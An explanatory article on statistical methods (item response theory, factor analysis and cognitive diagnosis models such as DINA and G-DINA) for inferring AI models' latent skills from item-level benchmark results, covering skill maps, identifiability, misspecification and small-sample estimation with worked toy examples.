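# Inferring Latent Skills of AI Systems from Item-Level Results

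## From right and wrong answers to latent skills

Latent skill inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating what an AI model can do from a record of which test questions it answered correctly. Psychologists and education researchers developed the methods for human test-takers, mostly during the twentieth century. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. One aim is to find out where a model fails, since its overall accuracy gives little idea of this. A more ambitious hope is to use a model's inferred skills to predict how it would do on tasks nobody has given it, including tasks too dangerous to try.

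Two models can get the same total score with different strengths. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that had similar accuracy on a set of finance questions, the general-purpose GPT-4o and the finance-specific FinMA. GPT-4o tended to do better on calculations, such as the net change in cash, while FinMA was stronger on concepts, such as identifying total equity.

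Here is a toy version with invented data. Four models answer six finance questions, and a 1 marks a right answer. The bottom two rows show which questions need calculation and which need accounting knowledge.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
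| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Needs calculation* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| *Needs accounting* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

A leaderboard would rank A and B level, although they have no right answer in common.

An item is a single question or task. The response matrix is the grid of answers, with one row per model and one column per item. Calculation and accounting are latent skills, which an analyst can't observe directly and has to infer from the pattern of answers. The bottom two rows form a skill map, or Q-matrix, which shows the skills each item requires. The map in the toy example is correct, but in practice an expert, a language model or an algorithm has to produce it, and it may be wrong.

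In the 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo treat all AI evaluation as inference from observed responses to latent properties. According to their chapter on data, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, when the items are long tasks for AI agents, a row usually stands for a model plus its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors. Any ability inferred from that row therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

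### One ability per model

The simplest methods give each model a single number for ability. In item response theory (IRT), a formula then turns that ability and the properties of an item into the probability of a right answer. The two-parameter version is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on item $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point.

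Suppose item 5 has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and model C has ability 1.5. The exponent is $-2(1.5-0.5)=-2$, so C's chance of answering correctly is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. For a model with ability −0.5, the same formula gives about 0.12.

If every item has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, in which the total score contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, includes a proof that, among models in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, only the Rasch model has this property. A and B have the same total score, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter formula, items with higher discrimination count for more, so one of them could get a higher estimate than the other.

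But the system with the higher ability must then have the better chance on *every* item, provided the discriminations are positive. In the matrix, A does better on items 1 and 2, and B does better on items 3 and 4. A single ability can produce that pattern only by luck, which is quite possible with four items. The same reversal across hundreds of items would be strong evidence that the test draws on more than one ability.

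### Several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and adds up their contributions. With two,

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_j+a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+a_{j2}\theta_{i2})}}$$

Here $d_j$ is an intercept that makes the item easier or harder overall, and the two $a$ values are loadings, which set how strongly success depends on each ability. In their review *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain that the analyst builds a skill map into the model by fixing the loading at 0 wherever the map has a 0, so accounting ability can have no direct effect on item 1. These zeros also help make the model identifiable, meaning that only one set of parameter values fits the distribution of the data.

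Suppose model A has a calculation ability of 2 and an accounting ability of −1, and item 5 has an intercept of −1 and both loadings equal to 1. The sum is $-1+2-1=0$, so A's chance of answering correctly is 0.50. If A's calculation ability were 4 and its accounting ability stayed the same, the sum would be 2 and the chance would be 0.88, so a high enough calculation ability can make up for weak accounting.

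Often the data are whole benchmark scores instead of single answers. The linear factor model handles those with the same weighted sum, minus the S-shaped curve:

$$Y_{ij}=d_j+a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+a_{j2}\theta_{i2}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The last term is random noise, and the latent variables are now called factors. For example, a finance benchmark might have an average score of 60, loadings of 10 on calculation and 5 on accounting, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A has an ability of 2 in calculation and −1 in accounting, so its expected score is $60+20-5=75$. The probability that A scores above 80, which is more than one standard deviation above the expected score, is about 0.16.

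Factor analysis works backwards from correlations to loadings. Suppose a second benchmark loads 8 on calculation and 0 on accounting, with a noise standard deviation of 6. If the two abilities are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance of the benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings, $10\times 8+5\times 0=80$, and their correlation is 0.65. An analyst sees only this correlation and those between other pairs of benchmarks, and looks for a small number of factors that could have produced them all.

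Linear factor models and multidimensional IRT are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that if a continuous score follows a linear factor model and the analyst records only whether it clears a threshold, the resulting right-or-wrong data follow a version of multidimensional IRT.

### Skills as present or absent

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the sliding scales with a checklist. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and its mastery profile is a string of ones and zeros. The best-known version is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It starts from an ideal response,

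$$\eta_{ij}=\prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

where $\alpha_{ik}$ is 1 if model $i$ has skill $k$, and $q_{jk}$ is 1 if the skill map lists that skill for item $j$. The product equals 1 only if the model has every listed skill. Noise then enters through two numbers for each item:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=(1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

The slip parameter $s_j$ is the chance that a model with all the required skills still gets the item wrong. The guess parameter $g_j$ is the chance that a model missing at least one of them gets it right anyway.

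Suppose item 5 has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. Model A has calculation but lacks accounting, so its ideal response is $1\times 0=0$ and its chance of answering correctly is $0.9^0\times 0.2^1=0.2$. Model C has both skills, so its chance is 0.9. Model D has neither, and its chance is also 0.2, so A's calculation skill gives it no advantage over D on this item.

We can use the same numbers to infer a profile from the answers. Suppose all six items share those slip and guess rates and all four possible profiles are equally likely beforehand. If A has calculation only, the probability of its exact row of answers is $0.9^2\times 0.8^4$, about 0.33. If A has neither skill, the probability is $0.2^2\times 0.8^4$, about 0.016, and it is far lower under the other two profiles. The posterior probability of "calculation only" is therefore 95%.

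Model D is harder to classify. Its only right answer, on item 4, could be a lucky guess, or D could have the accounting skill and have slipped on item 3. The calculation gives a 63% probability that D has neither skill and a 36% probability that it has only accounting. Multiplying probabilities like this also assumes local independence, meaning that once the skills are fixed, one answer carries no further information about another. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption.

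Evaluators can check whether D is guessing on item 4 by asking it the same question fifty times, with fresh random sampling each time. This works for a language model without memory between sessions, but not for a person, who would remember the question. Ten right answers out of fifty would look like guessing, while forty-five would not. Repetition estimates D's chance of answering that one item correctly, but it doesn't show why the chance is high or low.

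### When one skill can make up for another

DINA and multidimensional IRT give different results for model A on item 5. DINA uses a conjunctive rule, in which a model needs all the required skills, while multidimensional IRT uses a compensatory rule, in which strength in one skill can offset weakness in another.

The right rule depends on how a model can fail the task. If the solution is a chain of steps that each use a different skill, a model that lacks one of those skills will get the answer wrong, however strong its other skills are. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, chose DINA for competition mathematics for this reason. Compensation is more plausible when a task can be solved in several ways. A model that can't recall a formula might derive it, and a model that can't solve a multiple-choice question outright might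 rule out three of the four options.

There are rules in between. DINO, the "or" version of DINA, lets any one of the listed skills suffice. G-DINA, a generalised form, starts from a baseline chance, adds something for each skill and adds a further amount for having skills in combination. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, adopts G-DINA because the authors considered DINA's all-or-nothing rule too restrictive. For item 5, let the baseline be 0.2, with 0.2 more for calculation, 0.1 more for accounting and another 0.4 for having both. The four rules then give these chances of a right answer:

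| Rule for item 5 | A (calculation only) | B (accounting only) | C (both) | D (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional IRT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DINA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| G-DINA | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

(The IRT row assumes calculation and accounting abilities of −1 and 2 for B, 1.5 and 1.5 for C, and −1 and −1 for D.)

The rules give roughly the same probability for C, but for A their probabilities range from 0.20 to 0.90, even though they agree on which skills A has. Answers can help decide between the rules on the test itself, but there are none for a task that nobody has run. On the test, A and B both got items 5 and 6 wrong. If item 6 behaves like item 5, those four wrong answers have a probability of 0.41 under DINA and 1 in 10,000 under DINO.

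### Where the methods came from

Factor analysis began with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which Spearman argued that a common element explained the correlations between quite different mental tests. Spearman's method allowed for one general factor, shared by all the tests, and a specific factor for each test. In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), Thurstone objected that analysts often found group factors, which are common to some tests and absent from others, and that Spearman's technique could handle these only indirectly. Calculation and accounting in the toy matrix are group factors. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), Thurstone described the general problem as "isolating the different mental abilities".

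Chen and colleagues give the rest of the history. Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out a general framework for IRT in a 1968 book that also introduced Allan Birnbaum's two-parameter formula. Kikumi Tatsuoka's 1983 work is the usual reference for the Q-matrix, and the standard reference for DINA is from 2001.

IRT and cognitive diagnosis need answers to individual items, but for a long time AI developers mostly published averages. More item-level data is now available. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full item-by-item response matrices. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Liu and colleagues had results from 2,765 language models on 903 mathematics problems.

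The new data differ from the data the older methods were designed for. Educational testers typically have many pupils, a moderate number of items and a handful of skills. One matrix in the Stanford inventory has 48 models and 12,257 items. The number of skills can also be larger. Liu and colleagues worked with 28, which allows $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible mastery profiles. Classical estimation methods sum over every profile, which is impractical with so many, so Liu and colleagues estimated each model's profile directly. IRT also treats test-takers as independent of one another, whereas language models come in families built on a shared base model.

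### From the test to an untested task

Suppose a bank wants to know whether model C can review a company's lease contracts and restate its balance sheet. Nobody has given C this task. An analyst who answers from the toy matrix is making an inference with four steps:

1. C's answers reveal its latent skills.
2. Those skills are calculation and accounting, as the labels say.
3. The lease review needs those skills.
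4. The skills combine on the lease review as they did on the test.

If all four hold, and the lease review has the same slip rate as item 5, C's chance of success under DINA is 0.9. The National Academies' *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) describes standard test theory as a special type of reasoning from evidence, and like any such reasoning, it can fail at any step.

Validity concerns whether the evidence justifies each step. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, Truong and Koyejo define a test as valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Scores alone can't establish this, so in practice they judge validity by how well the evidence and theory support a particular interpretation. More items and tighter error bars give a better estimate of how C would do on further questions *of the same kind*, but they are not evidence that C can review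 a lease.

Whether the answers reveal skills at all depends partly on how many there are. Kuang and colleagues had finance specialists write three questions for each of 70 financial concepts, then gave all 210 to 30 language models. With the slip and guess rates used above, a model that has mastered a concept is only about 2.5 times as likely to get exactly two of its three questions right as a model that hasn't. Unless other questions also involve the concept, that result is weak evidence for any single entry in a mastery profile, however carefully the questions were written.

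The name given to a latent skill can be wrong even when the statistics look excellent. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the hypothetical case of a coding benchmark that ranks models very consistently but takes its items from a popular tutorial site. The models trained on that site rank highest, so the benchmark measures a real latent variable, but that variable is memory for particular solutions rather than coding skill.

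A real example is bAbI Task 15, a set of small deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a factor analysis in which the items fell into three clusters. All 240 items in one cluster had the answer "sheep", 326 of the 329 in another had the answer "wolf", and the third held nearly all the items whose answer was "mouse" or "cat". The models differed at least partly in their leaning towards particular animals, which an analyst who trusted the benchmark's description would have mistaken for a difference in deductive skill.

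The response matrix contains no information about whether the new task needs the tested skills. The lease review may require keeping track of information across two hundred pages or noticing that a document is missing, and no item in the toy test measures either skill. Real tests have similar gaps. Kuang and colleagues found that the accounting questions in an existing finance benchmark concentrated on a few concepts, such as total revenue and net income, and neglected others, such as taxes and changes in equity. A skill map could describe every item on such a test perfectly and still omit the skill that determines success on the new task.

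The last step, that the skills combine as before, is hard to apply to an untested task. Analysts estimate each item's slip, guess, difficulty and loadings from answers to that item, and an untested task has no answers. The analyst has to borrow estimates from items that seem similar, but those items may differ greatly from the task in length. If the lease review consists of ten stages that each resemble item 5, and C has a 0.9 chance at each, independently of the others, then C's chance of getting through all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

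## What mathematics and simulations say about wrong skill maps

In the lease example, we assumed that calculation and accounting were the skills behind the answers. With real data, somebody has to write the skill map, and they can get it wrong. A large enough response matrix sometimes exposes the mistake. In other cases, quite different sets of skills fit the answers equally well, and more answers of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

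### Rotating the skills

In multidimensional IRT, abilities affect the answers only through a weighted sum. Let $\mathbf{a}_j$ be the loadings of item $j$, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ the abilities of model $i$, and $R$ any rotation. Then

$$\mathbf{a}_j^\top\boldsymbol{\theta}_i=(\mathbf{a}_j^\top R)(R^{-1}\boldsymbol{\theta}_i)$$

Multiplying the loadings by a rotation and the abilities by its inverse leaves the sum unchanged, and with it every predicted probability.

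Model A had a calculation ability of 2 and an accounting ability of −1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives it two new abilities. One is the sum of the old pair divided by $\sqrt2$, which comes to 0.71 and looks like general ability at finance. The other is calculation minus accounting, also divided by $\sqrt2$, which comes to 2.12 and looks like a lean towards calculation. The loadings turn too (the old ones here are 1 wherever the map has a 1):

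| | Loadings on calculation, accounting | Loadings on general ability, lean | A's weighted sum, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | −1 |
| Item 5 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1 |

Item 5 now needs one skill instead of two, while items 1 and 3 now need two instead of one. A's chance of answering each item correctly is unchanged. If the old abilities were uncorrelated and equally spread across the models, the new ones are too, so the distribution of abilities gives no reason to prefer either pair.

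Both pairs of skills fit the same test answers equally well, and choosing between them makes no difference to predictions for more questions like those on the test. The choice matters when an analyst has to state in words what an untested task needs. Suppose the lease review has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1 on a single skill. An analyst using the first pair might decide that the skill is accounting, which gives A a 27% chance of success, while one using the second pair might choose general finance ability, which gives A a 67% chance.

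Fixing loadings at 0, as a skill map does, stops the rotation, but the data can't test the first few zeros. With two skills that may correlate, an analyst can transform almost any fitted solution so that item 1 has no accounting loading and item 3 has no calculation loading. Those two zeros only define what "calculation" and "accounting" mean. A third zero, say for accounting on item 2, is a claim that the answers can refute. For 28 skills, the number of untestable zeros is $28\times27=756$.

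Information from outside the response matrix can also fix the axes. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) splits ability on tests that combine pictures and text into parts such as visual, textual and joint, and anchors the item parameters in the structure of each item. The axes can then no longer be rotated freely, but the results depend on the anchors being right.

A similar ambiguity affects the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on 500 real software issues. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs and split each agent's ability into a part due to the language model, a part due to the scaffold, and a remainder specific to the pair. If a model has run in only one scaffold, and that scaffold has run only that model, the data determine only the total, so ability can be shifted between the model and the scaffold without changing how well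 the analysis fits the data. On this leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold.

In the fit to all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds were properly crossed, the shares were 81% and 14%. Even these are rough, since the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. The 38% was only weakly based on data, because for most runs the split depended largely on the statistical assumptions about how widely the effects vary.

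### When answers can identify the map

Cognitive diagnosis models avoid the rotation problem because they treat each skill as either present or absent, and a 45-degree rotation would produce other values. They have other ambiguities, the most harmless of which is relabelling. Researchers usually write a skill map with one row per item and one column per skill, so the bottom two rows of the toy table become columns. If those two columns are swapped, along with the corresponding entries in every mastery profile, the probabilities stay the same. The answers could at best reveal that there are two skills and which items need each, so researchers have to read the questions to name the skills.

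Even that much requires a suitable test. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, proved exactly what DINA needs if the answers are to determine the map, the slip and guess rates and the proportions of each profile together:

- Completeness: for every skill, at least one item requires that skill and no other.
- Distinct columns: after setting aside one such item per skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.
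- Repeated measurement: at least three items require each skill.

The toy map meets the conditions. Items 1 and 3 isolate the two skills, items 2 and 4 keep the remaining columns distinct, and four items require each skill. Removing two items at a time shows why each condition is included.

If items 3 and 4 are removed, every remaining item that requires accounting also requires calculation. Model B, which has only accounting, and model D, which has neither skill, then both have an ideal response of 0 on every item, so no number of answers can tell them apart. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) describes completeness as a long-known requirement for separating all the profiles. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2011) includes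 it among its sufficient conditions for recovering the map itself from answers, and recommends a complete map unless the analyst has additional information.

Removing items 2 and 4 instead still leaves each skill with an item of its own and three items in total. But outside those single-skill items, the two skills' columns are identical, because items 5 and 6 both need both skills. Gu and Xu show that for any slip and guess rates on such a test, infinitely many other values give the same distribution of answers.

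Without items 5 and 6, each skill has only two items. Suppose half of all models have calculation, independently of accounting, and items 1 and 2 both have slip and guess rates of 0.2. Then half the models get each item right, and 34% get both right. The percentages are the same if 70% of models have calculation and both items have a slip rate of 0.30 and a guess rate of 0.04. The answers therefore support an estimate that half the models can calculate and an estimate that 70% can equally well.

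Two items are too few to determine the statistical model's five unknowns, which are two slip rates, two guess rates and the share of AI systems with the skill. Two items have four possible answer patterns, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the data provide only three free numbers. With a third item, there are seven unknowns and seven free numbers.

If the two skills are correlated, the accounting answers carry some information about calculation, and four items can be enough. Gu and Xu checked this with 100 random sets of parameters and simulated samples of 100 to 100,000 test-takers. The errors shrank towards zero as the samples grew, but more slowly when the skills were nearly independent.

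These requirements still apply when an expert supplies the correct map. Gu and Xu had derived the same three conditions for a known map in an earlier paper, *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017). In the example with two items per skill, the analyst knew the correct map and still couldn't determine how many models could calculate.

G-DINA depends less on single-skill items. In the earlier table of rules, it gave B a 0.30 chance of answering item 5 correctly and D a 0.20 chance, so an item that needs both skills can still distinguish B from D. Gu and Xu prove that a G-DINA map is identifiable for almost all parameter values if the test contains two non-overlapping sets of items, each with a different item for every skill, plus at least one further item per skill. These items may require other skills as well. Each skill still needs at least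 three items when the map is unknown.

These results are useful for designing a test, but they are harder to use as a certificate for an existing one, because the conditions apply to the *true* map. Liu and colleagues grouped their mathematics problems into 28 clusters by the similarity of their text, and the starting map gave each problem one skill, that of its cluster. Such a map is complete by construction. If every problem about, say, probability also needs algebra, the true map may not be complete, and checking the draft won't reveal it. (Liu and colleagues did let the answers revise the draft afterwards.)

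Gu and Xu also assume that every combination of skills occurs in the population. With 28 skills, 2,765 language models could cover at most about one in 100,000 of the possible combinations. Some combinations may never occur because one skill builds on another. If no model has accounting without calculation, a map listing only accounting for item 5 and a map listing both skills predict the same answers for every existing model. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) gives versions of the conditions for this situation. The answers can determine the map with all implied prerequisites included, or with all of them removed, but not which requirements the test's author should have listed. The two maps would predict different answers to item 5 for a model that had accounting but not calculation.

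### An error that hides in the slip rate

So far the trouble has been that the answers leave the skills undecided. A map can also be plainly wrong and fit well.

Let item 5 need both calculation and accounting, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and suppose the map lists only calculation. Half of the models that can calculate also know accounting. The success rate among models with calculation is then

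$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$$

DINA with the wrong map can fit this by setting the slip rate to 0.45. It then predicts a success rate of 0.55 for models with calculation, which matches the data exactly. The guess rate already accounts for the 20% success rate of models without calculation. The average success rates therefore don't reveal that the map is wrong, though the item seems rather error-prone.

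If 90% of the models in a new generation that can calculate also have the accounting skill, their true success rate is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83$. The prediction is still 0.55, because the slip rate was estimated from the old population. If only 10% had the accounting skill, the true rate would be 0.27 and the same prediction would be far too high. The direction of the error depends on how common the accounting skill is among the new models, and the map doesn't list that skill for this item.

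An analyst may be able to catch this error before the population changes. Suppose items 3 and 4 are on the test and the map correctly lists accounting for them. With the same slip and guess rates throughout, models with calculation would get item 5 right 77% of the time if they got item 3 right and 28% of the time if they got it wrong, whereas the wrong map predicts 55% for both groups. But if item 5 is the only item that needs accounting, and accounting is unrelated to the other tested skills once calculation is held fixed, the wrong map reproduces the whole distribution of answers, so no test of fit could detect the error.

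With language models, another check is to repeat the item. If the slip rate were 0.45 for every model that has the calculation skill, each would get about 27 or 28 right answers in fifty attempts. Under the true map, some would get about 45 and the others about 10. Such a split shows that the models differ in something the map has missed for this item.

Hidden errors of this sort also occur in models other than DINA. When Bulut refitted the 35 crossed coding-agent runs without the term for particular model-scaffold pairs, the scaffold's share of the variance rose from 14% to 19%, because some of the effect of those pairs was attributed to the scaffold.

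Slip rates can differ greatly between groups of real test-takers. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* compares 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in Johannesburg on a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics. It fits each group separately with a map of three skills: applying vectors, relating concepts and reading visualisations. On question 24, the estimated slip rate was 8% for the American students and 93% for those in Johannesburg. Someone applying the American rate in Johannesburg would expect students with the required skill to answer correctly 92% of the time, but the Johannesburg estimate implies that they did so only 7% of the time.

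The Johannesburg estimates also have slip and guess rates that add up to more than 1 for 13 of the 30 questions. On those questions, students whom the model classed as having the skills did worse than students it classed as lacking them. The overall fit was still adequate in both groups by the study's criterion, which is a reason for caution about relying on overall fit.

This doesn't mean that the map omitted a skill, because the two groups may have covered different topics or read the questions differently. The authors favour the explanation that the groups reasoned differently. They point out that their ratings of how much each question differed between the groups stayed the same when they used a second map. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the ratings rest mainly on an effect size calculated from the raw success rates in the two countries, which don't depend on the skill map.

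### Simulations with a known true map

Nobody knows the true skill map for real students or language models, so researchers study wrong maps in simulations, where they write the true map, generate answers from it, corrupt the map and see what the analysis gets wrong. *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy* (Rupp and Templin, 2008), the study later researchers usually start from, used DINA with four independent skills and a test that covered all 15 possible combinations, from each skill alone to all four together.

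*10/01/2012 Q-matrix misspecification*, a set of reading notes on the study by Li (2012), lists twelve conditions. In some, Rupp and Templin deleted a required skill from the single four-skill item, the four three-skill items or the six two-skill items. In others, they added an unnecessary skill to items that needed one, two or three. In a mixed condition, they added and deleted skills across 14 of the 15 items, keeping the total number of requirements balanced. In the rest, they built false dependencies into the map, for instance by making two skills always appear together.

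Deleting a skill inflated the slip rate of the affected items, and adding one inflated the guess rate. Both effects were specific to the items with the wrong entries, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find the mistakes. The arithmetic of the previous example gives an idea of the sizes to expect. Suppose half the test-takers have each of four independent skills, the analyst knows everyone's profile, and true slip and guess rates are 0.1 and 0.2:

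| Error in the map | Parameter affected | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required skill missing, others listed | Slip | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Unneeded skill added to a one-skill item | Guess | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Unneeded skill added to a three-skill item | Guess | 0.20 | 0.25 |

(These are calculated values, not Rupp and Templin's estimates.) In the bottom row, few test-takers have all three needed skills but lack the unneeded fourth, so their right answers barely change the guess rate. An unneeded requirement on a complicated item could therefore easily go unnoticed, and complicated items are common in AI benchmarks. The mistake would still produce badly wrong predictions for a population in which many test-takers had the three skills without the fourth.

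Rupp and Templin also found high misclassification rates for people whose combination of skills no longer appeared in the map, as the completeness condition would suggest. If every item that lists one of two skills also lists the other, the model can't distinguish a person who has only one from a person who has neither. The errors are therefore concentrated in particular skill profiles, and average accuracy across all test-takers can hide them.

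A high slip or guess rate is hard to use as a warning sign, as Li points out. The study gives no threshold for when a rate is too high, and an analyst working with real data has no true value to compare it with. A slip rate of 0.45 could mean a skill missing from the map, an ambiguous question or an error in the answer key.

### Letting the answers correct the map

Empirical validation turns these symptoms into a search for a better map. Jimmy de la Torre published an influential version for DINA in 2008. In outline it works like this:

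1. Fit the model with the draft map and estimate which skills each test-taker has.
2. Take one item and one candidate row, meaning a possible list of skills for that item. Divide the test-takers into those with all the listed skills and those missing at least one.
3. Subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. The result equals $1-s-g$, where $s$ and $g$ are the slip and guess rates the item would have with that row.
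4. Propose the row with the largest difference, and repeat for the other items.

The original method searches by adding skills to a row one at a time, because trying every possible row takes too long when there are many skills.

De la Torre and Chia-Yi Chiu extended the idea to G-DINA in 2016. A single difference no longer works there, because having only some of the required skills can also raise the chance of success. They group test-takers by which of the candidate skills each one has, then calculate how much the success rate varies between groups, weighting each group by its size. *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules* describes this index as the weighted variance of the probability of success. A row that includes every skill always has the highest variance or ties for it, so the analyst picks the row with the fewest skills that still reaches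 a large share of the maximum, such as 95%.

Here is what both indices give for items 5 and 1 in the toy example, if the four profiles are equally common and the analyst has classified every model correctly:

| Candidate row | Item 5: difference | Item 5: variance | Item 1: difference | Item 1: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.35 | 0.031 | 0.70 | 0.123 |
| Accounting | 0.35 | 0.031 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
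| Both | 0.70 | 0.092 | 0.47 | 0.123 |

For item 5, both methods select the correct two-skill row. For item 1, the difference method selects "calculation" alone. The variance is equal for "calculation" and "both", so the variance method selects the shorter row, "calculation". In a real sample, chance variation would make the variance for "both" slightly higher, which is why the cut-off is necessary.

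The table depends on correct classifications, which come from the draft map. Suppose mistakes elsewhere in the map cause the analyst to misjudge whether 40% of the models have the accounting skill. The difference for item 5's correct row then falls from 0.70 to 0.33. The row for calculation alone still scores 0.35, so the method keeps that wrong row. Validation can repair a few bad entries in a mostly sound map, but it can't be relied on to fix a map that is bad throughout.

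The search also cannot propose a skill that has no column in the skill map. If the analyst never thought of "keeping track of a long document", the search will return the best combination of calculation and accounting.

A skill map can also be fitted to chance features of one sample. *Measuring students’ learning progressions in energy using cognitive diagnostic models* addresses this by dividing the data in two and starting the validation on the first half. For most items, $1-s-g$ ranged from 0.103 to 0.883. One question, about which material conducts heat best, had a value of −0.002, so students with the listed skills did no better on it than the others. This is a strong reason to re-examine the question, though we can't tell from the value alone whether the map, the wording or the teaching is at fault.

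More than one group of physicists has mapped the skills in the Force Concept Inventory, the mechanics test from the two-continent comparison, so it is useful for judging such proposals. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* prints three maps side by side: the authors' original, the version that a standard validation program suggested, and one from another research team. The program suggested changing the skills listed for about half of the 30 questions. Nearly all of the changes added skills, and about a dozen questions ended up with all three skills.

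The two human maps agree on 27 of the 30 questions. The other team had also consulted the statistics, and its paper, *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), marks which of DINA's suggested changes the team adopted. So people who had seen such suggestions mostly kept shorter lists of skills than the program recommended.

The physicists could agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same idea of how students ought to solve a problem. But there is a plausible reason to distrust the program's additions. Students who are good at physics tend to do well at everything, so those classed as having the visualisation skill are likely to do better even on a question without a graph. The variance index can then make visualisation look relevant to that question. This would explain why the suggestions run almost entirely in one direction, though nobody has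 shown that it is the cause here.

A more cautious procedure treats the suggestions as a list of entries to reread. In *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), three coders compared DINA's suggestions with the definitions of the learning objectives and changed the map only if all three agreed. They changed 20 of 754 entries (2.7%). The statistics flagged an item about two falling balls of different weights, but the coders needed to understand the physics to identify the missing requirement. They concluded that rejecting the tempting wrong answer requires knowing both that gravity pulls harder on the heavier ball and that the two balls still have the same acceleration.

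This much expert attention is expensive for AI benchmarks with thousands of items, which is one reason researchers have turned to language models to write the maps.

### Few models and many items

Identifiability theorems describe what could be determined from the complete distribution of answers. A real benchmark provides only a sample from that distribution, often with a dozen or a few dozen models. Adding questions does little to make up for having so few models, because each new question has its own difficulty and loadings, which can be estimated only from the models that attempt it.

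In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the parameters. They compared four fitting methods across 18,000 simulated conditions. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over all the abilities a language model might have. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of plausible parameter values. Variational inference uses a simpler approximation that is faster to compute, and the fourth method uses a neural network.

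Classical estimation could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable methods ran, but their estimates of item properties and even their rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in modern AI benchmarks, where abilities normally cluster because models come in families.

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers. They advise analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the estimation recovers the values they put in. This makes more sense than a universal minimum sample size, because the number of AI models required depends on how many parameters each item has and how the abilities are spread.

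*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit the two-parameter formula to results from 15 models, although it cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers. The fit included a penalty to keep the discriminations reasonable, but it hadn't converged after 333 iterations and two million function evaluations. The discriminations stayed in range, but the abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. These values are absurd on the scale of the earlier examples, where a gap of 1 between ability and difficulty already made a large difference. The fit of the simpler one-parameter formula converged and preserved the models' ranking.

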